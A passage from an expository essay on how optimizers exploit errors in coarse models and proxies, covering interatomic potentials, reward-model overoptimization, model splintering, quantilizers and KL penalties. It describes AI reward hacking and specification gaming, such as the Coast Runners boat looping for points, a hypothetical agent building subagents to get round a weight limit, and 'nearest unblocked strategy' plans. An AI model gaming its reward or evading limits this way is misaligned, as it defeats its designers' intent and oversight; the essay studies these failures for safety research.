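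In silver perchlorate (AgClO₄), all twelve potentials failed. The true structure contains units of one chlorine atom surrounded by four oxygen atoms, but the searches found structures containing pairs of oxygen atoms, as in oxygen gas. Eleven potentials predicted that these were more stable than the true structure by 157 to 221 meV per atom, and the twelfth by about 10,000 meV per atom. These errors are large, since competing structures often differ by only a few meV per atom. Marcial and colleagues conclude that the potentials had not learned enough about molecular oxygen to rule it out inside a solid, and they expect retraining to fix this. *Symmetry-restricted energy landscapes as a benchmark for machine learned interatomic potentials* (2026) notes similar trouble in several other searches, which ended in unphysical structures for which a DFT minimization would not converge.

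For most other compounds, the same amount of optimization led to the right structure. Marcial and colleagues left one compound out of their main comparison because too many of its structures were nearly tied, which leaves ten besides silver perchlorate. Four of the twelve potentials gave the correct structure for all ten. Excluding M3GNet, the oldest, the potentials were right in 98 of 110 combinations of potential and compound. In three of the 12 misses, the search hadn't found the true structure. In the other nine, the potential gave a wrong structure a lower energy than the true one, but usually by less than 8 meV per atom.

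The pressure was about the same in every search, so it can't explain why the search failed for silver perchlorate but mostly succeeded for the others. Marcial and colleagues attribute the successes to the familiar parts that make up the correct structures. One compound of lithium and boron, for example, contains clusters of six boron atoms that occur in many other borides. Two of the compounds have structure types that were identified only recently, but their local atomic arrangements are common in other metals. The potentials had therefore already learned the relevant local arrangements, although the complete structures were new.

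Comparing M3GNet with PET-MAD, another of the potentials, suggests that variety in the training data matters. M3GNet was trained on about 200,000 structures and got only one of the ten compounds right. PET-MAD was trained on about half as many, but its dataset was designed to be extremely diverse, and it got nine right. The two models also differ in architecture, so we can't be sure that the data made the difference.

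For a compound of magnesium, boron and carbon, one search found a structure more stable than any reported before, and every version of DFT that the team tried confirmed this. Dismissing all of a strong optimizer's surprising results as errors would have meant discarding this structure.

But DFT is also an approximation. For Na₂CN₂, a search found a loosely packed structure that the standard version of DFT predicted to be 1.9 meV per atom more stable than the known one. All the other versions the team tried predicted it to be less stable, by 16 to 56 meV per atom. That first prediction is therefore probably an error of the standard version, which had supplied the training data for nearly all the potentials. A more detailed model can expose a coarse model's errors only where the detailed model is reliable.

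### Learned reward models

Chatbot developers often use a reward model, a neural network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. It gives each answer a score, and the developers optimize the chatbot to get high scores. The reward model is most reliable on answers like the ones people have compared, but optimization can produce quite different answers.

Measuring the effect with human judges would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimized answers for a proxy's score and scored the same answers with the gold model.

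In the simplest method, best-of-n, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Gao and colleagues measured optimization pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the distribution of chosen answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-n, it is log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score, counted from its starting level, follows the formula

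gold score = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The score rises until d reaches α/2β, then falls, and is back where it started when d reaches α/β. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 (figures added here for illustration). The best result then comes from choosing among about 1,400 answers. Choosing among about 200 billion would be no better than taking the first answer. The proxy's own score keeps rising, so someone who watched only the proxy would not notice the decline.

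Gao and colleagues proposed this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 and the formula still held, which is better evidence than a curve fitted after all the results were in. Reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, produced a similar rise and fall, described by a slightly different formula. Larger proxies and more training data both helped.

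Gao and colleagues expect most of the decline to come from the extremal form of Goodhart's law. For instance, if longer answers were better in its training data, a proxy may learn to reward length and then give high scores to answers that are far too long. Independent bell-curve noise in the proxy wouldn't explain the decline, because it produces only the benign form of Goodhart's law.

Length can't be the whole explanation, however. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4 to judge the results. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse, which suggests that the optimizer still had other flaws to exploit.

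Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how the decline depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for one using larger models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, selected the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score each proxy could reach.

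This peak grew very slowly, roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the exact form is uncertain, but any rule under which the peak grew much faster fitted clearly worse. Aouad and colleagues also derived an upper limit from a simplified mathematical model:

average gain ≤ σ √( 2 min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

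K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the proportion of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so more optimization can help if K is small. Once K exceeds the second term, only more data can raise the limit, and not by much. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit by about 37% if p is 1.

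The theory also gives a rule for how much to optimize: K should grow with the logarithm of pM. If p stays at 1, multiplying the amount of data by 500 would roughly double the amount of optimization worth doing. So an amount of optimization that is fine for one reward model may be far too much for another trained on less data.

In the simplified model, going beyond this point need not do harm. The proxy that Aouad and colleagues use in their proof gives each answer its expected true reward, given the comparisons. If the comparisons provide no information about an answer, it gets an average score, so the optimizer won't choose it over one that is known to be good. A trained neural network may instead give an unfamiliar answer a very high score. Missing information alone therefore limits what optimization can achieve, but the result gets worse only if the proxy overestimates unfamiliar answers.

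In both gold-model studies, the gold model used in place of human judges is also a neural network, and it may share some of the proxies' flaws. An answer that exploits a shared flaw would get a high score from both, so human judges might notice a decline sooner than the experiments suggest.

### Odd inputs and odd realizations

In structural design, chemistry and reward modelling, optimizers selected states that the coarse model scored too highly. The amount of optimization was a poor guide to when this would happen. A simple energy minimizer ended up in the holes in the lead potential, while searches with 10,000 minimizations each usually found the right structure for other materials. Failure depended more on whether the search could reach states unlike those on which the model was reliable, and whether the model's errors made those states look better than the alternatives.

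These are mostly failures on the score route, where the coarse model receives an unusual input, such as a checkerboard or a crystal full of oxygen molecules, and predicts a better result than the true one. In the 100-cell room, by contrast, the average was ordinary and only the distribution of heat was unusual.

Thompson's circuit is more like the room because it outputs a steady 0 or 5 volts, as an ordinary digital circuit does, but produces this output in a way that no digital designer would. Checkerboards also resemble the room in that their average density of one-half is unremarkable. But the optimizer selected them because the model exaggerated their stiffness, not because they were an easy way to reach that density.

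None of these experiments directly tests the cost route. Neither do the cholesterol trials, because researchers chose the diets, not an optimizer looking for the cheapest one. The evidence that optimizers exploit errors in a model's predictions is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they make coarse variables unreliable at ordinary values. But failures at ordinary values are harder to notice, so their absence from these studies is only weak evidence that they are rare.

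## Restricting the domain in which the abstraction is used

When a coarse model works in some conditions and fails in others, the obvious remedy is to state where it works and use it only there. Engineers do this routinely, for example by designing bridges with Newton's laws but correcting satellite clocks for relativity. *Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) argues more generally that decisions are more robust when they rest on estimates of real quantities, with the uncertainty stated, than on whatever is optimal inside an imperfect model.

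Restricting where a model is used is also easier than finding a coarse variable that works in every underlying state. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gives the example of a factory robot that sorts objects into two kinds. If people remove the unusual objects before they reach the robot, it doesn't need a rule for classifying them.

### Listing the allowed interventions

The simplest boundary is a list of allowed interventions, such as running a heater with its fan until the room's average temperature reaches 70°F. As the cholesterol trials showed, each entry has to specify how to change the coarse variable, not just its new value. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tsao, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) finds the same problem with totals such as calories and years of education, which social scientists often treat as single causes.

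For instance, researchers have used changes in restaurant prices to estimate how calorie intake affects body mass index. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that higher prices lead people to cut nine restaurant calories for every home-cooked one, and that eating 100 fewer calories a day lowers the index by 0.2 points if they are restaurant calories and 0.1 points if they are home-cooked. The estimated effect of cutting 100 calories a day is then 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.19 points. But if a government persuades people to cut 100 calories a day by cooking smaller meals, the index will fall by only 0.1 points.

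Tsao and colleagues show that the standard estimate is right if each component's effect is proportional to its weight in the total, or if the new policy changes the components in the same proportions as the old event did. They consider a policy that meets the second condition highly contrived. They also note that people often estimate causal effects because they want to try something new. A list limited to familiar interventions is therefore safest in the cases where people least need a model.

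### Abstractions that hold in nearby environments

A list of interventions doesn't cover changes in background conditions. A coarse model of a room may work in mild weather and fail in a storm. Felekis and colleagues use "environment" for the probability distribution of the variables set outside a model, such as the weather. Definitions of an exact abstraction range from requiring it to hold in one environment to requiring it to hold in all of them. Felekis and colleagues consider the strictest kind infeasible to learn, because it would take data from infinitely many environments, many of which nobody can produce or observe.

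They propose something in between. The abstraction has to hold, as nearly as possible, in every environment within a distance ε of the observed one. They use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one has to move probability, on a kind of average, to turn one distribution into another. If every outdoor temperature rises by 3 degrees, for example, the distribution of temperatures moves by 3. The objective, in simplified notation, is:

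min over T of [ max over ρ within ε of ρ̂ of ( average over ι of e(T, ρ, ι) ) ]

T is the abstraction map, ρ̂ the observed environment, and e the abstraction error after intervention ι in environment ρ. The algorithm alternates between shifting the data, within the allowed distance ε, to make the error as large as possible and adjusting the map to reduce that error. If ε is 0, only the observed environment counts, and as ε grows, the requirement approaches consistency in all environments.

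Felekis and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the worst-case error. For a single intervention it is (r_h + z + r_ℓ‖T‖)², where z is the mismatch in the observed environment, r_h and r_ℓ are the shifts allowed in the coarse and detailed models, and ‖T‖ is the largest factor by which the map can stretch a shift. If z is 3, r_h is 1, r_ℓ is 2 and ‖T‖ is 1.5, the limit is (1 + 3 + 3)² = 49, compared with 9 if no shift is allowed. The guarantee therefore weakens quickly as the set of environments grows.

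In the experiments, they compared their method with a version that has a radius of 0 and so ignores other environments. They tried a radius chosen by their theory, which should be large enough to include the true environment, and also reported whichever radius worked best:

| Test | Error at radius 0 | Error at theory's radius | Error at best radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images of coloured digits, heavy noise | 22,201 | 215 | 48 |
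| Battery manufacturing, heavy noise | 320 | 297 | 268 |
| Simulated lung-cancer data, some interventions matched wrongly | 306 | 459 | 304 |

The improvement on the digit images is very large, since the best competing method there, which learns from observations alone, had an error of 471. The battery results varied too much between runs for the difference to mean much. On the lung-cancer data, the theory's radius did worse than no robustness at all, though the theory doesn't cover wrongly matched interventions. The best radius is also hard to use in practice, because one can identify it only from the test results. In the simpler simulations with little or no noise, a radius of 0 did slightly better, which Felekis and colleagues describe as a downside of robustness.

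Felekis and colleagues' objective takes the worst case over environments but, to keep the computation practical, only an average over interventions. This is the main limitation for our purposes, because an optimizer that chooses the intervention can still pick the one with the largest error. The noise in their tests was also random, unlike an optimizer's choices.

An optimizer may also leave the set of nearby environments. A radius of 1 allows a variable to land 100 units away with probability 1 in 10,000, since √(0.0001 × 100²) = 1. But if the optimizer produces that value every time, the distribution moves by 100, and the guarantee no longer applies.

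### A model that includes its own boundary

Armstrong makes the boundary part of the definition of a model. He describes a model as a triple, M = {F, E, Q}:

- **F** is a set of features, such as the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of a gas.
- **E** is the set of environments in which the model works. Here an environment is a combination of feature values, not a probability distribution.
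- **Q** gives the probability of some features given others, such as the pressure given the other three.

E is the model's domain of validity. For the ideal gas law, E contains ordinary temperatures and pressures. For Newtonian mechanics, E excludes extreme speeds, energies and gravitational fields. Armstrong describes environments by their features because nobody has direct access to the underlying reality.

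Someone still has to notice when a system crosses the boundary. Armstrong proposes comparing the old model with a refinement, which covers at least the same environments and is better by some standard, such as accuracy. For example, the van der Waals equation refines the ideal gas law by adding a feature that differs between gases, the volume that a mole of the gas's molecules takes up. "One litre of gas at standard temperature and pressure" then splits into one litre of nitrogen, one litre of oxygen and so on. A map *q* converts the refined model back to the old one by dropping the new feature, much as the abstraction map τ drops detail.

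Difficulties arise when someone has defined a goal using the old features. Armstrong uses "model splintering" for cases where the old features, or a reward based on them, no longer apply in one clear way. His example, from Yudkowsky, is a factory that handles "rubes" and "bleggs". Rubes are smooth red cubes that contain palladium. Bleggs are furry blue eggs that contain vanadium and glow in the dark. Suppose a robot gets one point for each rube. Counting the red objects, the smooth objects or the cubes gives the same total, as does any weighted average of those counts.

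New features don't necessarily cause problems. If some rubes turn out to be reddish purple but are otherwise normal, we can still count them sensibly. But a single furry red cube, even among a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs, is enough to make the rules give different counts. The reward then has several natural extensions, and its original definition doesn't determine which is right.

Armstrong's definition of splintering depends heavily on what counts as natural. "Count the red objects except this one" fits past experience just as well as "count the red objects", so without a preference for simple rules, even another ordinary rube would splinter the reward. Armstrong admits that the definition contains "weaselly terms" and suggests measuring splintering by degree.

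### When to be cautious or ask

Armstrong proposes that an AI should become more cautious when its reward splinters, or ask people which extension they want. Such an AI can still act freely where the extensions agree. Asking works if people have a clear preference they haven't spelled out, but less well if they are unsure themselves. For example, "honour" once seemed to be a single thing, but has since split into reputation, integrity, chastity and several other ideas.

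The factory also shows why an optimizer might cross the boundary. Suppose the robot has learned to give an object 1 point for being a cube, 0.5 for being smooth and 0.5 for not glowing, and to subtract 1 for being red. A rube gets 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 1 and a blegg gets 0, so nobody will notice the mistake about colour during training. Armstrong points out that the robot can classify an object correctly even when it sees only the colour, because it infers the other features. But if the robot could paint, it would find that painting a rube blue raises its score to 2. A check for splintering would flag the blue cube, because counting red objects and counting cubes give different answers for it.

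He also advises comparing new situations with the original training environment, not with the latest version of the model. Suppose that in training all red objects were cubes and all cubes were red. The robot then moves to a more varied factory while tracking only colour, so it keeps counting red objects. Later it starts to track shape as well, and still counts red objects. Each step seems natural, but nothing in training determined whether people wanted red objects or cubes.

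The same check could catch a planner that warms a 100-cell room by heating a single cell. "Keep the average at 70°F" could mean keeping the average of all cells at 70°F, keeping every cell near 70°F, or keeping the cells around the desk near 70°F. These interpretations are equivalent in every room that a fan has mixed, but not in the room with one hot cell. A planner that compared its plan with the detailed states of ordinary rooms would therefore have a reason to ask which one is meant before acting, even though the average temperature is ordinary.

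One reader of Armstrong's proposal pointed out that a system can leave its domain without revising its model. A classifier that has seen only black cats and white dogs may learn to tell them apart by colour, and will then mislabel a white cat while using the same features. Armstrong's definition covers this case, since a refinement can add environments without adding features. But the classifier would detect the problem only if it had evaluated shape as an alternative rule, and training does little to encourage this once colour works perfectly.

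The same reader thought that measures of uncertainty could prevent many failures but would never detect every bad situation in advance. Armstrong replied that detection is a matter of degree, and that he was more interested in automating what an AI does next. Partial detection may be enough for ordinary use, but it is less reassuring with a strong optimizer, which may choose an undetected failure that scores well even if there is only one.

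Another reader imagined a factory manager who keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. The robot's rule naturally extends to sorting these too, so the robot would see no ambiguity and no reason to ask. To make the right exception, it would have to keep track of what the display case is for.

### Filters that rule out checkerboards

Structural engineers have successfully restricted the designs to which they apply a coarse model. Their optimizers used to produce checkerboards of solid and empty squares because a simple model of the metal overestimates how stiff these patterns are. The model is reliable where the density of metal changes gradually, so Bourdin (2001), in *Filters in topology optimization*, replaces the density at each point with a weighted average of the densities within a fixed radius and calculates the stiffness from that average.

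If the radius covers several squares, the program treats a checkerboard as a uniform region of half-dense metal. It already penalizes such regions, so the optimizer no longer gains anything by choosing a checkerboard.

Bourdin explains in *Filters* that engineers already used a similar filter as a rule of thumb. Bourdin proved that with a fixed filter, an optimal design exists and designs calculated on finer and finer grids approach an optimal one. Without a filter or some other restriction, designs calculated on finer grids can keep developing smaller holes and never converge.

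Bourdin tested this on a beam with a load in the middle. Compliance measures how much the beam bends under the load, so a lower figure is better. On a grid of 60 by 20 squares, the filter was smaller than a single square and had no effect, so checkerboards appeared, and the calculated compliance was 223.4. On a grid of 90 by 30, the filter covered three squares in each direction, the checkerboards disappeared, and the compliance was 232.3. Bourdin attributes the 223.4 to artificial stiffness. An engineer couldn't have recognized the error from that figure alone, because the finest grid, where the filter worked, gave a similar compliance of 224.5.

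The designer has to choose the filter's radius, and a larger filter rules out more of the fine details that make a structure efficient, along with the checkerboards. When Bourdin made the radius a little over three times as large, compliance on a 150 by 50 grid rose from 232.5 to 281.7, or about 21%.

The filter works because engineers knew exactly which failure to exclude, and because it acts on the detailed design. The program averages the squares before it calculates the stiffness, no matter how the optimizer arranges them. A limit on only the beam's overall density would not have helped, since a checkerboard has an ordinary density of one-half.

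### Checking each step against the detailed model

Often nobody knows in advance where a coarse model fails. An improvement in a cheap model doesn't guarantee an improvement in the detailed one, as Alexandrov points out in *On Managing the Use of Surrogates in General Nonlinear Optimization and MDO*. Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues (1998), in *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models*, deal with this by moving the boundary during the search:

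1. At the current design, they match the cheap model to the detailed one, so that both give the same value and the same slope in every direction.
2. They use the cheap model to look for a better design, but only within a certain distance of the current one. This is the trust region.
3. They evaluate the new design with the detailed model and divide the actual improvement by the predicted one.
4. They keep the new design if it is really better. If the ratio is below about 0.10, they shrink the trust region, and if it is above about 0.75, they enlarge it. Then they repeat the process.

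Suppose the coarse model predicts that a change will make an aircraft part 10 kilograms lighter. If the detailed model shows a saving of 8 kilograms, the ratio of this saving to the predicted one is 0.8, so the search keeps the change and can take a larger step next time. If the saving is only half a kilogram, the search keeps the change but takes a smaller step next. If the part turns out heavier, the search returns to the old design and takes a smaller step from there.

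Large errors in the coarse model far from the current design don't mislead this search for long, because the two models match at the current design and the coarse one becomes accurate once the region is small enough. Alexandrov and colleagues argue that under mild conditions, mainly that the detailed model is smooth, the search approaches a point where the detailed model's slope is zero. This is usually a design that no small change can improve, but a search restricted to small regions can miss a much better one further away.

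The check can catch only problems in what it measures. Suppose a detailed simulation tracks all 100 cells of the room, but the planner still looks for the cheapest way to reach an average of 70°F. A plan that skips the fan and leaves one cell hot would pass, because the room averages 70°F and skipping the fan saves a cent. It would fail if the check also required the simulated desk to be warm.

### When no bad solution is within reach

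In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. An AI trained to maximize the score becomes very good at the game, but the score only approximates what people want. For example, bricks further back are worth more, so the AI tends to aim for those first, even if people would rather it finished the round quickly. This does little harm because the AI can only move the paddle and, unless the game has a bug, can score only by breaking bricks.

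Giving a system few controls isn't enough. OpenAI trained an AI to maximize its score in Coast Runners, a boat-racing game that, like Breakout, has only a few controls. The AI learned to drive in a circle and collect the same three power-ups repeatedly, while crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race. This was possible because a boat can score in Coast Runners without making progress in the race, whereas scoring in Breakout requires breaking bricks.

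Both games allow far too many sequences of moves for anyone to examine them all. Even so, Breakout is safe because every good way of scoring involves playing well. A similar claim is much harder to establish for an AI that acts in the real world, where there are many more ways to score well and the results are harder for people to evaluate.

### Obeying the letter of a boundary

Outside games and simulations, people often have to describe a boundary in words. The description is itself coarse, so many detailed states satisfy it. An optimizer may find one that follows the wording but defeats the boundary's purpose.

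In Yudkowsky's example of the agent that has to fill a cauldron, the designers worry that it will flood the building, so they forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material. This is enough for the intended job, since four ten-litre buckets of water weigh 40 kilograms. But the agent stays under the limit while building other agents, and these build more agents, which flood the building. The limit restricts the damage only if the agent does all the work itself.

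The article *Nearest unblocked strategy*, on Arbital, a reference site that covered AI alignment, describes how an AI whose plan is blocked tends to choose the most similar plan that isn't, because similar plans share the features that made the first one attractive. In the article's example, an AI with the goal of making people happy starts planning to give them heroin. When the programmers penalize this, it considers cocaine, and when they penalize every known drug, it looks for a new one. When they forbid it to drug people by force, it plans to build a separate machine to do so, then to pay other people to do it, and then to run advertisements that persuade people to take heroin voluntarily.

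According to Arbital, this problem arises only if an AI searches for ways to achieve a goal, the domain is too complicated for people to check every similar option, and the designers can't define exactly what they value. Tic-tac-toe is too simple for the problem to arise. If we forbid a player to use the centre, we can check that none of the other eight squares is almost the same as the centre. Chess is too complicated to check in this way, but a designer can define checkmate exactly and so doesn't need a growing list of bans.

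People sometimes behave the way Arbital describes. When a government outlaws a profitable practice, businesses often switch to one that is barely legal. A reader of *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* mentions an early computer example, Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, which devised strategies for a naval wargame. When the rules changed, the program repeatedly found new strategies close to the ones that no longer worked. This did no harm, since the purpose was to win under whatever rules applied, but it shows that a search can get around a patch without any intent to defy the people who wrote it.

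*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* proposes that an AI should learn the purpose behind the bans it is given. If a cleaning robot's owners forbid it to break white vases, then blue ones, then red ones, it should infer that it shouldn't break any vases. Rules against vacuuming the cat and bleaching paintings might eventually teach an AI not to imprison children, but the post leaves open whether this would work.

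One commenter was optimistic because neural networks tend to learn simple rules, and "don't break vases" is simpler than "don't break white vases". Another replied that the unwanted rule is sometimes simpler. If people give rewards by pressing a button, "get people to press the button" may be simpler than a description of what they are rewarding. The post's author later said that the post no longer really reflected their views. Today's language models would easily work out the rule about vases, so this part of the problem now looks smaller. But the rule an AI infers is still a coarse description, and a strong search may find cases that the rule misclassifies.

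A commenter on the Arbital article objected that nobody sensible would build an AI to maximize a goal and then rule out bad solutions one by one, because such a design is hopeless. This is a good reason to doubt the heroin story as a prediction. But other designs also need some boundary on where they use a coarse model if they rely on one that fails in places.

### Approved actions are coarse too

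Arbital recommends listing the kinds of action an AI may take, rather than the kinds it may not. This is safer because actions the designers didn't think of are forbidden by default. But each approved action can be carried out in many ways. "Run the heater with its fan" includes running the fan at its lowest speed or pointing it into a corner, and a planner designed to save electricity might choose the lowest speed.

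Armstrong's triple has a similar weakness if its environments are too coarse. Suppose E contains every room with an average temperature between 60°F and 80°F. E then includes the room with one hot cell. Armstrong's rule for extending a reward R to a refined model is R\*(e\*) = R(q(e\*)), so every detailed state keeps the reward of the old environment it belongs to. The room with the hot cell therefore earns the full reward, and no splintering occurs. The planner would have a reason to ask only if E were limited to the detailed arrangements that an ordinary heater and fan produce.

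A more detailed boundary is harder to get around, but also harder to write. For a heater with one switch and a fixed fan, the designer can leave out most details because the planner can't control them. The boundary must be much more precise if the same task is given to a robot that can rearrange the room.

### Checking the options an optimizer chooses

People can use a partly wrong boundary if they can check the detailed truth at each new point. A trust region may start out far too large, but this leads only to a few rejected steps. Without such checks, people may not find out that a boundary is wrong until damage has occurred.

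Checking an optimizer's choices also takes far less work than testing a model in advance. Random tests need millions of trials to find a one-in-a-million failure. But suppose an optimizer searches ten million candidates and ranks the ten or so failing ones at the top. Someone who checks its choices in order finds a failure on the first check and a sound candidate after about eleven.

This works only if the check measures everything that matters. It also has to come before the action, or the action has to be reversible. Chemists can calculate the energy of a proposed crystal before anybody makes it, but nobody can quickly test the long-term effects of a new drug.

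The check can also have errors, and if people keep rejecting candidates until one passes, they are selecting for those errors too. This matters little when the check is a direct measurement, such as a thermometer reading, but more when it is another model or a person's opinion of a plan too complicated for them to follow.

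## Penalizing departure from the states where the abstraction holds

A designer can let an optimizer leave familiar states but penalize it for doing so. The designer measures how unusual each choice is under P, the base distribution under which people found that the abstraction worked, and subtracts a corresponding penalty from the choice's score. This requires knowing that failures are rare under P, but not which states fail, whereas drawing a boundary requires deciding in advance which states are safe.

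### Rewarding probable states

Armstrong, who proposed that an AI should watch for model splintering, also suggested a penalty of this kind. He was concerned about features that never vary in training. For example, an AI that learns to tell happy humans from sad ones has seen only humans, so nothing in its training discourages it from replacing them with humanoid robots. His "feature-preserving" reward should keep such background features as they were:

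R′(e) = (max R − R(e)) × log Q(e)

R(e) is the original reward in environment e, max R is its highest value in training, and Q(e) is the probability of e under the training model. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so as long as R(e) is below max R, R′ is zero or negative and falls as e becomes less probable.

The formula fails in the states a strong optimizer is likely to reach. If a state earns exactly the training maximum, the first factor is zero, so there is no penalty, however improbable the state is. If it earns more than the maximum, both factors are negative and their product is positive, so improbable states get a bonus.

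Both things can happen in the 100-cell room. Suppose the planner earns 100 cents for an average of 70°F and pays one cent for the fan. The fan ran in every training room, so the training maximum is 99 and an ordinary room at 70°F gets an R′ of 0. In the room with one hot cell, the planner skips the fan and earns 100. If that room's log-probability is −1,000, its R′ is (99 − 100) × (−1,000) = 1,000, and a room with the same earnings and a log-probability of −2,000 would get 2,000. If the fan were free, the planner would earn the training maximum in both the hot-cell room and the ordinary room, so both would get an R′ of 0.

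Armstrong mentions adding a multiple of R′ to the original reward, but this penalty also vanishes at the maximum and changes sign above it. A plain additive penalty, R(e) + α log Q(e), avoids this because its size doesn't depend on the reward. An ordinary room with a log-probability of −10 scores 99 − 10α and the hot cell scores 100 − 1,000α, so the planner prefers the ordinary room whenever α is above about 0.001.

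However, an additive penalty favours the most probable state, which can be atypical. In 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, all heads is about 234 bits more probable than any particular sequence with 600 heads. An optimizer that maximizes log-probability will choose all heads. If the penalty is measured in bits, an optimizer subject to it would give up to about 234α of reward to get all heads instead of a sequence with 600 heads.

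We could instead penalize any difference from the usual log-probability, which is about −971 bits for these tosses. But every sequence with 600 heads has exactly that log-probability, including 600 heads followed by 400 tails, so a penalty based only on a state's own probability is the same for all of them.

A penalty on improbable states doesn't necessarily discourage rare failures. If one micro-state in a million fails and all million are equally likely, the failing one is penalized no more than the others. To penalize it more, the designer would have to group the states so that the failing one falls into a small, improbable group. Armstrong does suggest grouping similar worlds, but a designer who knew which grouping isolates the failures could exclude them directly.

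Armstrong thinks his penalty is almost certainly too restrictive to be useful. If time is one of the features, everything that happens after training is improbable. If all the humans in the training set share some trait, the AI loses reward for any human without it. He suggests adding more examples, including robots as negative examples, or exempting certain features, such as time. He warns that each exemption also makes new errors possible.

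### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting an optimizer without scoring the probability of individual states. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes this optimizer, called a quantilizer. It ranks the actions in a base distribution, which might describe what people would do, by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. For example, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could draw 1,000 plans from the base distribution, keep the ten with the highest expected utility and carry out one of those at random.

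The guarantee follows from a property that Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states as a lemma. A quantilizer keeps only a fraction q of the base probability and scales it up to 1, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If S(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, then S(a) ≤ P(a)/q. Multiplying both sides by the action's error c(a), which can't be negative, and adding up over all actions gives:

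Σ S(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ P(a) c(a)

The average error therefore grows by a factor of at most 1/q, whichever actions the errors affect. In the one-in-a-million example, where the failing candidate has an error of 100, the average error under P is 0.0001. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has an average error of at most 0.01. If q is one in a million, the bound is 100, so the quantilizer could choose the failing candidate every time.

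Suppose the scores of ordinary candidates follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. A quantilizer then gets:

| q | Average score if no candidate fails | Upper limit on average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 68 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 77 | 0.01 |
| 0.0001 | 90 | 1 |
| 0.000001 | 99 | 100 |

The score rises slowly as q shrinks, while the limit on the error grows in proportion to 1/q, so a quantilizer with a moderate q gets much of the benefit of optimization with very little of the risk. According to MIRI, Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal among strategies that limit expected costs in this way.

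The bound also applies when the optimizer is minimizing cost. If people who heat the 100-cell room skip the fan once in 10,000 times, and the plans that skip it are the cheapest, a maximizer would always skip it, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would skip it only 1% of the time. MIRI notes that an agent which accepts any good enough plan might build a maximizer to carry it out, like the agent that fills a cauldron by building more agents. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if building a maximizer is very rare under its base distribution.

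Choosing the best of n answers gives similar protection. An answer can be chosen only if the model draws it, and the chance of that in n draws is at most n times the answer's base probability. The average error therefore grows by a factor of at most n. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) also notes that whether this method finds a rare exploit depends on the exploit's base probability and the number of draws.

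When errors are common, even a modest number of candidates can be too many. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied robots that choose among candidate actions by predicted scores for safety and success. With more candidates, the robots more often chose actions whose scores were too optimistic. The researchers then tried soft selection, which picks at random but favours higher scores. With 75 candidates, some settings raised the share of tasks completed safely by 8 to 9 percentage points over the 43.8% achieved without selection. Very soft selection lost most of this gain.

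The advantage of quantilizers also depends on how the proxy errs. Carey shows that they have the best guarantee if the proxy can greatly overrate an action but underrate it only by a limited amount. If only overrating is limited, either copying people or fully optimizing the proxy has a better guarantee. If neither is limited, only copying people has a guarantee.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated games by training them to imitate the human demonstrations with the highest proxy scores. In one game, a robot was supposed to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward, so a full optimizer leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers had better true scores than the optimizer in all three games. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better in the hopping game than an imitator of all the demonstrations, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than that imitator in the other two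 games. The guarantee applied only in one of those two, a pinball game. It limits harm but doesn't ensure an improvement, and Carey's learned imitators only approximated true quantilizers.

The protection can also disappear over a series of choices. Suppose a failure requires six particular steps, each with a base probability of 0.1, so it has a one-in-a-million chance of happening. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that chooses each step separately may take all six with certainty if each is the highest-scoring option at the time. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The designer can restore the original bound by treating a whole plan as a single action, but this requires a base distribution over whole plans.

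### KL penalties

AI developers more often use the KL divergence, which measured optimization pressure in the reward-model experiments. During training, they subtract β times the divergence from the reward, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence compares whole distributions, so it doesn't favour the single most probable state. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) that always produces 1,000 heads diverges from the coin by 737 bits, while one that tosses the coin has a divergence of zero.

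The KL divergence is an average of logarithms, so it allows an action to become vastly more likely as long as the optimizer doesn't take it too often. If an optimizer puts a share *a* of its probability on a failure with base probability *p*, and leaves the rest in proportion, the divergence is:

a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − p))

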